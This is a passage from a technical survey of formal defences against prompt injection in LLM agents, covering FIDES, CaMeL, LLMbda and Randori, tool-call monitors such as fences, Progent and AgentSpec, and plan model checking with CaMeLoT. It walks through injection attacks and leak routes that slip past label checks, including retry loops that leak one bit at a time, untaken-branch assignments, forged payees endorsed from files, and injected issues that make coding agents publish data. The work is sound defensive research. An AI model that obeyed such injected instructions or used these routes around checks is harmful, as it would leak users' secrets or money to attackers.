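FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, has a planner that chooses one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does, instead of writing a whole program in advance. When a tool returns a result, the planner compares the label of each part with the label of the conversation so far. It shows the model any part that would leave the conversation's label unchanged, and stores the rest in variables, showing the model only their names.

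Alice can now have the summary sent to her accountant. The planner fetches the email and hides its text in a variable. It then has a quarantined model summarise the text, stores the summary in a second variable, and requests a message to the accountant with that variable as the body. The planning model has read nothing untrusted, so the decision to send and the recipient are both trusted. The policy can require this while allowing an untrusted body. As with a fixed plan, the attacker can still influence the message's wording.

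The confidentiality rule would block this message, because the accountant is not among the readers of the original email. Costa and colleagues point out that a builder may enforce only the integrity rule here. Any release of data then happens in a trusted context, so one can assume that the user intended it, as Alice did in this case.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something about the contents of a hidden variable. If Alice asks for a calendar entry whenever an email proposes a meeting, the planner has to know whether the email proposes one. FIDES lets the planner ask the quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no. The answer's label records both this restriction and the answer's untrusted origin, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer where it would block free text. The attacker then controls at most one bit of the planner's input, or at most log₂ n bits if the answer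 must come from a fixed list of n options.

By design, FIDES also allows some leaks through implicit flows, in which a secret affects which action happens without appearing in the data. Suppose the assistant emails a colleague the words "call me" only if Alice's balance exceeds 10,000. The message doesn't contain the balance, but its arrival reveals that the balance is above 10,000. Costa and colleagues judge that preventing all such flows would be too restrictive, since it would effectively ban publicly visible actions after any tool call that may read a secret.

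They aim instead for a property called explicit secrecy. Let d be the datastore, meaning everything the tools can read and write, and write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two datastores agree on all their public entries. A run that starts from d₁ defines a function g, which applies the same tool calls with the same arguments to any datastore. The property requires

for every run starting from d₁, with effect g, and every d₂ ≈ d₁: g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

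Explicit secrecy, the property FIDES has, requires a given sequence of calls to have the same public effect whatever the secrets are. It does not compare runs in which different secrets lead to different calls, and its formal version treats the model as deterministic. Garby and colleagues at one point credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem, but explicit secrecy is weaker than noninterference.

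Read literally, the stated property is even weaker than the description suggests, because the arguments are fixed inside g. Suppose one call returns Alice's account number to the planner and the next sends it to a web server. The function g then contains the number as a constant, so it has the same public effect on every datastore, and the run satisfies the definition. FIDES's label check would still block the second call, but the stated property alone would not protect Alice.

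To test security, Costa and colleagues paired each user task with every attacker task in the same AgentDojo environment. Attacks succeeded in 152 of these pairings against a plain GPT-4o agent without checks, and in none against FIDES with its policies enabled. Both counts exclude cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo to have misclassified. AgentDojo supplies no labels, so they marked as untrusted every field that at least one of its attacks targets. This makes the zero less informative than it looks, because developers of a real system have to choose labels before they know where attacks will come from.

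The checks also reduced task completion less for FIDES than for a plain agent. With policies on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the plain agent under the same kind of checks, and the lead grew to 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model at the time. Many of the remaining failures were correct refusals, including on several banking tasks that require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The tests did not use the restricted yes-or-no answers, so they don't show how safe that relaxation is in practice.

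### Two leaks that CaMeL's labels miss

CaMeL tries to track implicit flows. Its interpreter keeps a program-counter label, which records what the current branch depends on. If a plan sends an email inside a branch that tests Alice's balance, that label is secret and the interpreter refuses the call. Garby and colleagues found two ways the secret can still leak.

The first involves an assignment on a branch the program does not take. Suppose a plan has two variables, *a* and *b*, which both start with the value "yes" and the label "public".

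| Step in the plan | Balance above 10,000 | Balance of 10,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is above 10,000, set *a* to "no" | *a* becomes "no" and secret | skipped, so *a* stays "yes" and public |
| If *a* is "yes", set *b* to "no" | skipped, so *b* stays "yes" and public | *b* becomes "no" and public |
| If *b* is "yes", send an email | email goes out | no email |

At the end, *b* shows whether the balance is high, yet it is labelled public in both runs. CaMeL changes a variable's label only when it executes an assignment to that variable, so the label on *b* doesn't change in the left-hand run, even though *b* keeps its value there because of a secret. Fenton described this problem in 1974. Like other breaches of noninterference, the leak is visible only by comparing the two runs.

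A standard remedy is to stop the program when it tries to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. That would stop the left-hand run at the first step. An observer might still notice that one run stopped and the other finished, but most information-flow systems accept a leak of this size.

The other gap allows that small leak to be repeated. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that tries again when a plan fails, and the loop does not track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, but the next attempt starts with clean labels. Leaking one bit per attempt can therefore reveal the whole secret, and fourteen attempts would be enough for a four-digit code.

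Neither gap alone lets an email take over CaMeL. The privileged model writes the first plan before it reads anything untrusted, so an attacker would need another way to make it write leaking code. The retry loop is one possible way, because the error messages the privileged model receives after a failed attempt can depend on data from that attempt. CaMeL censors these messages, but without a formal guarantee. The gaps still matter, because label checks are supposed to limit the damage from a bad plan too. Both are good reasons to want a proof, since careful engineers built the system and its labels looked right on each run.

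### Conversations that carry labels

LLMbda, the small language that Garby and colleagues define, makes the conversation with the model part of the program. A program can send a prompt, receive a response, clear the conversation or fork it. Forking runs some code on a copy of the conversation and then discards the copy. For example, a program can explain a text-processing task to the model once, then fork the conversation for each document, so that no document affects how the model handles the next one.

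These operations are enough to build a quarantined model. The program forks the conversation, clears the copy, uses it to ask the model about the email, and returns only the answer, so the main conversation never contains the email. The answer keeps its untrusted label, so the program can pass it to a tool but can't use it where a policy requires trusted data. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their architecture, while an LLMbda programmer writes it as a short function and can arrange it differently for another task.

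The conversation has its own label, which is the join of the labels of all its messages. A program may add to the conversation only if the program-counter label may flow to the conversation's label. The interpreter therefore stops a program that tries to write to a public conversation inside a secret branch, which applies the remedy for the missed assignment. If the model responds with code, the interpreter runs it under the conversation's label, so code that the model writes after reading an untrusted email can't produce a trusted value.

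Garby and colleagues tested an example similar to Alice's. A user asks an agent to find an email about a meeting and send its author a reminder, but the email contains an injected instruction to send a cancellation instead. An agent with a single conversation sent the cancellation. In a second agent, the model first wrote a program, which then read the email through a quarantined conversation. This agent sent the reminder. Its email tool rejects any message whose subject or body is untrusted, but it does not check the recipient. The agent extracted the recipient from the email, so the attacker could still have influenced where the reminder went.

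### What the noninterference theorem guarantees

The main theorem establishes termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Suppose an observer can see only values with label m or lower, and two sessions look the same to this observer at the start, for example because they differ only in Alice's account number. The observer should then get the same outputs with the same probabilities in both sessions, except for differences that arise because some runs never finish. Runs that a policy check stops count as unfinished.

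To state this exactly, let μ₀ and μ₁ give the probability of each visible outcome from the two starting points. Their totals can be below 1, and the missing part is the probability of not finishing. If (C₀, e₀) and (C₁, e₁) are the two starting conversations and programs, the property is

(C₀, e₀) ∼ₘ (C₁, e₁) ⟹ there is an ω with total at most 1 such that μ₀ ≤ ω and μ₁ ≤ ω.

Here ∼ₘ means "looks the same to an observer at level m", and the inequalities must hold for every outcome. Suppose the visible outcomes are "yes" and "no", with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 for one account number and 0.4 and 0.4 for the other. The smallest candidate for ω gives "yes" 0.5 and "no" 0.4, for a total of 0.9, so this pair passes. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 for one account number and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other, the smallest candidate would total 1.8, which exceeds 1, so the pair would fail.

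If every run finishes, both totals are 1 and the two distributions must be identical. Otherwise, their statistical distance is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. In the first example, the bound is 0.2 and the actual distance is 0.1. The guarantee is therefore weaker for agents that the checks stop more often. An LLMbda agent's retry loop is part of the program, so the bound applies to the whole loop, whereas in CaMeL each attempt can leak separately.

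The same formula covers integrity. If the observer sees only trusted values, two sessions that differ only in an attacker's email must look the same in this sense. The email can affect untrusted outputs and can stop a run, but it can't change a trusted output.

The proof constructs ω by running the program under modified rules, which stop a computation and return a dummy value as soon as it acquires a label that the observer may not see. This version finishes at least as often as the real program and never uses the hidden data, so it gives the same ω for both sessions. Garby and colleagues checked the argument in Lean for every program in the language.

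They also wrote the interpreter in Lean, so the theorems are about the program that calls the language model. The interpreter takes as input an "oracle", a fixed table with one reply for each possible request. Given the oracle, the interpreter is deterministic. Another theorem shows that running the interpreter with an oracle chosen at random produces exactly the probabilities in the noninterference theorem.

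In a live run, a network request to the model replaces the table. Lean treats that request as an unknown function, so the proof does not cover the network code. The theorem also assumes that each reply comes from a fixed distribution that depends only on the conversation. All data sources are part of the program, and Garby and colleagues say that a better version would include real interactions with external tools.

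### Endorsement on one part of the label

LLMbda has an explicit endorsement operation for tasks like paying Bob's invoice, where the payee has to come from untrusted content. The operation replaces the integrity part of a label and keeps the confidentiality part, so endorsing a value labelled (U, S) can produce (T, S) but never (T, P).

The result also includes the program-counter label. If the model writes code after reading an untrusted email, that code runs with an untrusted program counter, so any endorsement in it has no effect. An endorsement can take effect in a plan that the model wrote from Alice's request alone.

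A second theorem limits the damage from endorsement. For an observer who looks only at the confidentiality part of labels, the noninterference property still holds, whatever the attacker writes in the untrusted inputs and whatever the program endorses. A careless endorsement can make the assistant pay the wrong person, but it can't leak Alice's secrets through the endorsed value, apart from leaks through runs that don't finish.

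Endorsements can also build on one another. If a program endorses an attacker's text and later runs code based on it, the endorsements in that code take effect. Garby and colleagues describe a wrapper that marks each endorsed value and blocks the endorsement of anything derived from it. A second wrapper accepts only values from a fixed list, much like FIDES's restricted answers. The theorems still hold with either wrapper, but nobody has yet given a formal account of what the wrappers achieve. The fixed list also wouldn't work for paying a new bill, since nobody can list the account number in advance.

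FIDES and LLMbda relax their guarantees in similar ways, but LLMbda's relaxations are easier to audit. A reviewer can find each use of LLMbda's endorsement operation in a plan and judge whether it is justified. When FIDES admits a short untrusted answer or ignores an implicit flow, nothing in the run shows whether the release was intended or a leak.

### The Randori agent on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues tested the language by writing an agent called Randori and running it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori follows the dual-LLM pattern, and its privileged model writes a plan in LLMbda. Retrying a failed plan on real data would taint the next plan, so Randori first runs draft plans on an artificial account with harmless versions of the tools. Once a draft works, Randori writes the final plan for the real data. This plan may contain endorsements, which the model writes before any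 untrusted data can influence it.

The table shows how many of 48 runs without an attack completed the user's task. Each figure covers 16 tasks, with three attempts at each.

| System | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori, checks on | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Randori, checks on, no endorsement | not run | 30 | 26 |
| CaMeL, checks off | 32 | not run | 34 |
| CaMeL, checks on | 18 | not run | 18 |

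Randori performs about as well with its checks on as CaMeL does with its checks off, though the confidence intervals are wide. Turning on CaMeL's checks roughly halves its score. Garby and colleagues, not CaMeL's developers, produced these CaMeL figures by rerunning the system.

The comparison somewhat favors Randori, because Randori implements only a subset of CaMeL's policies and its tools are less strict about what they accept. It may also endorse values that CaMeL would refuse. Part of its advantage over CaMeL with checks therefore comes from permitting more, which is unrelated to having a proof. The result still shows that an agent can complete a useful share of these tasks inside a verified interpreter.

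The security test ran nine attacks against each of the 16 tasks, again with three attempts on each of the three models. The attacker succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack requires a tool call or file access that the user's task would never need, such as a payment during a task that only summarises past transactions. The dual-LLM design generally defeats those attacks without any labels, so the other 423 runs are the harder test of the label checks.

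Even the easier group is not completely safe without labels. In two of the CaMeL runs with checks off, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a plan that turned each instruction into a tool call, which let the attacker choose the tools. With the checks on, CaMeL resisted the attack in every run that finished.

Both of Randori's failures involved GPT-5.2 and the same combination of task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The plan endorsed the payee named in the file, which it would also have to do to pay a genuine bill, and the agent paid the attacker. Without endorsement, the labels block both this attack and the legitimate payment.

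These two payments are consistent with the theorems. Once a plan uses endorsement, the theorems guarantee only confidentiality, and sending money to the wrong payee is an integrity failure. The guarantee still limits what the two runs could reveal about the user's secrets. The figure of two in 1,296 is a count of runs on one benchmark, and the theorems do not establish how often such an attack would succeed elsewhere.

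CaMeL's developers found the same kind of case in their own evaluation and placed it outside their threat model. Garby and colleagues suggest that four systems, including FIDES, have reached the same limit of information-flow defences. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the failures in the other two systems involve hotel reviews, where an agent that merely quotes a review can trigger AgentDojo's test for a successful attack. The payment case is still a real limit, because the genuine bill and the forged one come from the same file and have the same label.

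## Restricting tool calls with a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor can decide whether to allow each tool call from a few facts about the run so far, such as whether the assistant has read an email yet. This requires much less than label tracking, which needs an interpreter that follows every value through the agent.

### A monitor for the mail assistant

Dongol writes a monitor's starting state, decision function and update function as a triple (μ₀, decide, next). *decide* takes the current state, a tool and the call's arguments, and returns "allowed" or "denied" together with a new state. *next* updates the state after other events, such as a read or a new model session.

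For Alice's assistant, the state is the set C of tools it currently holds, which starts as {Inbox, Fetch, Send, Notes}. Notes stands for writing to the notes file. Let R = {Fetch, Send, Notes} be the tools to withdraw. Then

decide(C, t, args) = (allowed, C) if t ∈ C, and (denied, C) otherwise;

next(C, event) = C ∖ R if the event is a read of untrusted content, and C otherwise.

When Alice asks for a summary of her latest email, reading it shrinks C to {Inbox}, so the monitor denies the web-page call that the attacker wrote into the email. Alice still gets her summary, because showing it to her is not a tool call. The monitor's decision does not depend on the email's wording, so a cleverer email would not change it.

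### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that can only watch a single run and stop it. It shows that if such a monitor stops every run that would break a requirement, and no others, then the requirement must be a safety property.

The argument is short. If a run breaks the requirement, the monitor has to stop it after finitely many steps, and it has only those steps to go on. It would therefore stop every other run that begins with the same steps. Since it never stops a run that meets the requirement, all of those runs must break it too. So, for a requirement P and every run τ,

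τ violates P ⟹ τ has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run satisfying P,

which is the definition of a safety property. This rules out liveness properties such as "every reply that Alice approves eventually goes out". It also rules out noninterference and relative security, which compare runs.

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property either. It can block a bad step only if the step passes through it and it can compute that the step is bad. "The assistant never sends sensitive data to an outsider" is a safety property, but no program can reliably decide what is sensitive.

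Alice's monitor is a little more flexible than Schneider's because it denies a call and lets the run continue, but it still observes only one run at a time. To get relative security from a monitor, someone has to find a stricter safety property that the monitor can enforce and prove that this property implies relative security. Dongol's fence theorem is such a proof. Most policy languages for agents enforce the rules their users write and leave users to work out what those rules achieve.

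### Three languages for writing rules

Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2024) developed an early language of this kind at the company Invariant Labs and ETH Zurich, and described it in *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*. Their analyzer works on a trace, which is the list of messages, tool calls and tool outputs so far. A rule consists of variables that stand for entries in the trace and conditions on those entries. Before each tool call, the analyzer tries every way of matching variables to entries and raises an error if any match satisfies all the conditions.

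Alice could forbid any pair x → y in which x reads the inbox and y fetches a web page. The arrow means only that x comes before y in the trace, not that anything from the email reached the web address. The rule therefore blocks a harmless weather lookup as well as a request that leaks email contents.

A call that passes the analyzer is guaranteed to violate none of the rules, whatever the email contained. But the guarantee covers only the rules as written, and people make mistakes when writing them. One example rule from Balunović and colleagues is meant to stop an agent from sending email after it has read a document with personal information, unless the recipient owns the document. As printed, the rule raises its error when the recipient *is* the owner, so it blocks the harmless emails and allows the ones it was meant to stop.

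*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a triggering event, a list of conditions and a response. A rule for payments might trigger on any transfer, check that the recipient is not a verified family member, and respond by asking the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider. Having the model reconsider is weak protection against prompt injection, because the same model may have just read the attacker's text.

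Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a coding agent, a household robot and a driving system. The rules caught over 90% of the risky programs that the coding agent tried to run. The robot had carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category without the rules, but carried out none in any of the ten categories with them. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The driving system obeyed the traffic rules in every tested scenario. Since Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they tested, the results show that the rule language can express useful rules, but are weaker evidence of protection against unforeseen risks. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

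Writing rules by hand for every request would be tedious, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write them. A Progent policy allows or forbids tool calls depending on their arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the monitor blocks any call that no rule covers. The model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted, and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information.

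The proposals are the dangerous part, since an attacker's text can influence them. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An SMT solver checks this condition. SMT solvers decide whether a logical formula about numbers, text and similar data has a solution. Here, a solution is a call that P′ allows and P does not. If the solver finds one, the change is an expansion and needs approval.

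Suppose Alice asks her assistant to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed her. The first policy allows only the search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent mail to Alice's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting messages, and Alice approves. Once the assistant has looked up her Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts only to her. This change removes permissions, so it takes effect immediately. If a later email causes the model to propose adding the tool for sending email, the solver detects that the change would expand permissions, and Alice can refuse it.

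Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals. In their tests with GPT-4o, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. However, the tests approved every expansion automatically, so these results reflect how well GPT-4o wrote policies, not the effect of monotonic confinement. The first policy alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so a user who reviewed each one would not get many approval requests.

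*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hand-written Progent policies remain error-prone and that the updates depend on a language model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver largely resolves the second objection, provided that someone actually reviews the expansions. An attacker can still stop a task by persuading the model to remove a permission the task needs. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on the text that the agent shows its user, and attacks that stay within the permissions the task requires, such as steering a purchase towards the attacker's product.

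Another of Progent's stated guarantees is false as written. An organisation can add a fixed general policy G, which the monitor consults before the policy P for the current task. Shi and colleagues state that the calls G and P allow together are a subset of A(G), the calls G allows alone. But when no rule in G covers a call, their procedure consults P, which may allow a call that G alone would have blocked by default. P still cannot allow a call that G explicitly forbids, so an organisation that relies on G should write explicit prohibitions into it.

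### When only a classifier can judge the condition

Balunović and colleagues let rules call classifiers, for example to detect personal information. A rule that treats a classifier's output as a yes or no can go wrong even when each classifier mistake is unlikely. Suppose the assistant is about to send an outsider a text based on two messages, and a classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first is confidential and 0.25 that the second is. With a cut-off of 0.5, the rule treats both as non-confidential and lets the text be sent, but the probability that at least one is confidential could be as high as 0.7.

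Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, keep the probabilities and compute an upper bound on the risk of the whole run, which the monitor compares with a single threshold. In their main example, an agent redacts file *a*, merges the result with file *b* and sends the merged file to a vendor. File *a* is sensitive with probability 0.9, file *b* is sensitive with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The merged file is sensitive if *b* is sensitive, or if *a* is sensitive and the redaction fails.

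The usual calculation assumes that these events are independent, so the redacted file is sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the merged file with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. But the events may be related. The redaction tool might fail on exactly the kind of data that *a* contains, in which case the redacted file is sensitive with probability min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1. In the worst case, the redacted file and *b* are never both sensitive, so the merged file is sensitive with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks calls at 30% would allow the file to be sent if it assumed independence, but would block it if it used the worst case.

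For longer runs, the exact worst case is the solution of an optimisation problem over all joint probability distributions that fit the known figures. With n yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ combinations to consider, which is too many for a monitor that has to answer quickly. Solko-Breslin and colleagues solve a smaller problem that keeps only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its answer is never below the exact one:

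exact worst-case risk ≤ computed bound.

If the computed bound is under the threshold, so is the true risk, as long as the input probabilities are right.

The tests used two sets of recorded agent runs, leaving out runs too complex for an exact comparison. The method blocked every call whose exact worst-case risk was too high, and at least 98% of the calls it blocked were in fact too risky. Decisions took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. On the first set, a method that assumes independence missed between 4% and 17% of the risky calls, depending on the threshold. The classifier probabilities were random numbers, so the tests check the calculation and not any real classifier.

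For prompt injection, the method is seriously limited by Solko-Breslin and colleagues' assumption that attackers cannot influence when the classifiers fail. This is reasonable for a classifier that reads only Alice's own files, but an attacker who writes the email that a classifier reads can look for wording that fools it. The bound also approaches 1 in long runs that merge many files, and the monitor then blocks everything. With a threshold of 0.2, the monitor by design allows calls with up to a one in five chance of a leak.

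### The fence theorem

A fence avoids these uncertainties because it only has to detect that a read has happened. The monitor for Alice's assistant is a fence, with R as the set of withdrawn tools. Dongol's theorem has two conditions on R:

- no trusted input gives the agent back a tool in R;
- every injected instruction calls a tool in R.

Under these conditions, the monitored agent is relatively secure against an event-level attacker, who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Relatively secure means that each of the monitored agent's leaks is already a leak of the reference agent. The result holds for every plan and every schedule on which the model obeys injections, provided that each obeyed injection is a single call and the run is finite.

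The second condition is hard to meet because the attacker decides which tools to name. In Alice's monitor, Inbox is not in R, so the theorem does not cover an email that makes the model read the inbox again. The model's request would leak something only if the attacker could see both the request and its arguments. Adding Inbox to R would make the theorem cover this case, but the assistant could then read only one email per session.

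To prove the theorem, Dongol places each run of the LLM agent beside a run of the reference agent with the same inputs. Until the first untrusted read, the model has nothing to obey and the two runs proceed identically. The read puts the attacker's text into the context and, in the same step, makes the monitor withdraw the tools in R. From then on,

the context contains untrusted text ⟹ the monitor denies every call to a tool in R.

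When the model follows an injected instruction, the monitor denies the call. The denial leaves the agent's memory, its place in the plan, and the monitor's state unchanged, so the reference agent can wait. When the LLM agent returns to its plan, the reference agent takes the same step and its own monitor makes the same decision. Both runs therefore send the attacker the same messages in the same order. They differ only in the waiting, which an event-level attacker cannot see. So if the attacker can distinguish two runs of the LLM agent, it can distinguish the two matching reference runs in the same way, as relative security requires.

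The proof treats the agent and the monitor separately, so the designer of a new kind of fence can use it with every plan after proving four facts about the monitor. One of these facts is that the monitor denies the withdrawn calls without changing its state.

The theorem for finite runs does not cover an assistant that serves Alice all day and never finishes its run. Dongol extends the theorem to endless runs, provided the model does not obey injections forever. Such an assistant eventually needs its tools back, but it must get them back only when a fresh session empties the context. If Alice's next request restored Send while yesterday's email was still in the context, the model could then obey that email.

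The guarantee also depends on how the assistant is deployed. A trusted interpreter has to run the plan, so that the model cannot skip or change steps. If the assistant issues several calls at once, the monitor must decide them one at a time. Neither denying a call nor displaying a result to Alice may have an effect that the attacker can see. For example, displaying a summary that contains an image would break this rule if her mail program loaded the image from the attacker's server.

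The Isabelle development has about 31,600 lines in 89 files and covers the general theorems and 25 example agents. Dongol produced the proofs with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Isabelle checked every proof, and Dongol compared each definition and theorem in the paper with its Isabelle version.

### Locks and budgets

A plan can also restrict itself by calling a special tool, Lock, after which the monitor allows only reads. Whether this helps depends on when the plan calls Lock. Suppose the plan reads an email and looks up Alice's account number, and the assistant has permission to call Send at the start.

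| Lock | Order of steps | When an injected message can go out | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | email, account number, Lock | between the email and Lock | the account number, or data already in memory |
| Middle | email, Lock, account number | between the email and Lock | data already in memory, such as notes from an earlier session |
| Early | Lock, email, account number | never | nothing |

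The middle position fails because an assistant usually holds other private data from the start, even though it has not yet looked up the account number when the lock takes effect. Dongol proves the early lock secure for every injection that makes a single call.

The monitor can limit Send to one message per run instead of withdrawing it, but this doesn't control which message is sent. In the earlier example, the assistant answers meeting requests with Alice's calendar and also holds a reset code. If the attacker's email makes the model send the code before the plan sends the calendar, the attacker gets the code, and the monitor denies the proper reply because the limit has been reached. The limit works if the plan sends its message before reading anything untrusted, which is possible for a daily report but not for an answer to an email.

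### Approving a tool and approving a message

Alice can keep Send available after an untrusted read by approving its use. In the simpler version, the monitor's state is a flag that Alice's approval sets and the next call to Send clears, whatever that call contains. If Alice approves a reply, but the model follows an injected instruction to send a different message first, the monitor allows that message, which can carry any private data in the assistant's memory.

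The safer version stores the exact arguments Alice approved and allows only a call that matches them. Let *s* be the private value the injection tries to send and *r* the reply Alice approved.

| Case | Injected call | Planned call | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* differs from *r* | denied | allowed | *r*, at the planned step |
| *s* equals *r* | allowed | denied, because the approval is gone | *r*, one step early |

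Only an attacker who can time the messages can tell the two cases apart. Dongol proves this version secure at the event level for every injection that calls Send, as long as the model does not obey forever. If *r* is an ordinary sentence and *s* is an account number, the timing leak is useless to the attacker because the two never match. The leak matters for an assistant that sends short codes or one-word answers, where *r* and *s* could plausibly match.

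### What a fence costs

If Alice asks her assistant to answer Bob's email, the plan reads the email and then calls Send. The fence has withdrawn Send by then, so Bob gets no answer. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and cannot answer Bob either.

Dongol's model of a reported incident has the same problem. An outsider filed an issue in a public software repository, and the issue made a coding agent publish private data in a pull request, a proposed change to the code. A fence prevents this by withdrawing the pull-request tool after the agent reads an issue. But the user had asked the agent to look at the open issues, and the fence would also block any pull request needed to fix one.

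A fresh session offers a way around this. The plan can read Bob's email, have the model draft an answer, store the draft in a variable, start a fresh session that restores Send, and send the draft. The theorem for fences that reopen at fresh sessions covers this plan, but only because a single injected call cannot alter a stored variable. A real model that has read a malicious email can write anything into the draft, including Alice's account number if that is in its context. Having Alice approve the exact text of each reply therefore gives better protection, though she has to take the time to read each one.

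Adding restrictions can also make an agent fail the test. Suppose a plan sends a report to the attacker by design, and an injection makes the agent fetch a web address that contains the same report. The agent is relatively secure, because the reference agent reveals the report too. If the builder removes Send but keeps Fetch, the reference agent reveals nothing, so the injected fetch counts as a leak. Conversely, Alice's summariser is secure with either the inbox tool or the fetch tool alone, but leaks with both. A builder therefore has to recheck the whole set of permissions after changing any of them.

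### What PlanTERS leaves out

Dongol limits PlanTERS to leaks through prompt injection. It leaves out hijacks that reveal nothing, networks of several agents, tools whose reply depends on the query, and side channels. It gives no probabilities and does not measure how much information a leak contains. It also treats the planner as trusted. If the planner misunderstands Alice and writes a plan to mail her account number to a stranger, the LLM agent and the reference agent both send it, and the theorem still holds.

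The most important exclusion is agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, because without a fixed plan they have no reference agent. A fence can still protect such an agent if, before the model reads the attacker's text, it withdraws every tool whose use the attacker can notice. The text then cannot affect any message that reaches the attacker, because the model sent all such messages before reading it. This protection fails if one of those tools must stay available after the read, as it must for an agent that answers email.

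## Checking the plan before it runs

A runtime monitor cannot enforce liveness properties, such as the rule that an agent closes every support ticket it opens. A checker can test such a rule in advance for a plan-then-execute agent, because the whole plan exists as a program before the agent calls any tool. The checker examines every run the program allows and rejects the plan if any run breaks a rule. An attacker's email may still affect which branch the agent takes, but the checker has already examined all the branches.

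CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, adds a model checker that examines the privileged model's Python plan before CaMeL's interpreter runs it.

### From a plan to a counterexample

Suppose a user asks an agent to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in the messages of a shared channel. The privileged model writes this plan:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
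address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", messages)
send_direct_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

Anyone who can post in the channel can plant a false address, so the operator has a rule against sending direct messages to untrusted recipients.

CaMeLoT parses the plan into a syntax tree, which shows where the program assigns variables, calls tools, branches and loops. It then builds a finite-state machine from the tree, with a state for each point in the program and a transition for each possible step. The machine for this plan has five states in a row: a start, one for each of the three statements, and an end.

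Next, CaMeLoT labels the states with facts. Every variable has one of four provenance levels, which from lowest to highest are trusted, user, untrusted and quarantined. A value computed from others takes the highest level among them. Text written directly into the plan is trusted, and anything the quarantined model returns is quarantined. CaMeLoT labels the state for the third statement with the facts that the plan is sending a direct message and that the message's recipient is tainted.

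The rule is a formula in computation tree logic (CTL), a language for describing the possible futures of a system:

AG(call_send_direct_message ⟹ recipient_trusted).

AG means "on all paths, always". CaMeLoT gives the machine and the formula to nuXmv, an existing model checker. nuXmv finds that the formula is false and returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of states that ends with a message to a tainted recipient. CaMeLoT translates the counterexample into English and prompts the privileged model for a repaired plan, which goes through the same check. The cycle stops when a plan passes or the agent runs out of attempts.

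Retrying is safer here than in CaMeL's own retry loop because the counterexample depends only on the plan and the rules, so the attacker can't influence the next attempt. However, some plans have no good repair. If Bob's address appears only in the channel, the planner should give up or ask the user. But it could instead guess an address and write it into the plan, and the guess would pass the check because text in the plan counts as trusted.

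### Always and eventually

Each CTL operator has two parts, one for paths and one for states along a path. A means "on all paths" and E means "on at least one path". G means "in every state along the path" and F means "in some state along the path". So AG φ means that φ holds in every state the plan can reach, which is a safety property. AF φ means that every path eventually reaches a state where φ holds, which is a liveness property.

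The two can be nested. For an agent that handles security alerts, Nikolaou and colleagues use the rule

AG(create_ticket ⟹ AF(resolve ∨ escalate)).

Whenever the plan opens a ticket, every path that follows must resolve the incident or escalate it to a response team. For example, a plan might open a ticket, resolve the incident if a scan finds malware, and otherwise end. The model checker rejects this plan, even though no single call in it is wrong, and returns the branch on which the ticket stays open.

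Two more operators express order. A[φ U ψ] requires φ to hold on every path until ψ becomes true, as in "do not isolate the computer until you have confirmed it is the right one". AX φ requires φ to hold in the next state.

An "eventually" result guarantees that every path through the plan contains the call that closes the ticket, but not that the call will succeed. The ticket server may be down, or CaMeL may refuse the call at run time. CTL formulas describe one path at a time, so they cannot express noninterference, and CaMeLoT leaves confidentiality to CaMeL's runtime policies.

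### Loops and branches as free choices

Before the agent has read anything, nobody knows how many emails a loop will process or whether a condition will be true. So CaMeLoT lets the machine either repeat or exit a loop after each pass, and take either branch at each condition.

This adds runs that the real program could never make, but it removes none:

runs of the plan ⊆ runs of the machine.

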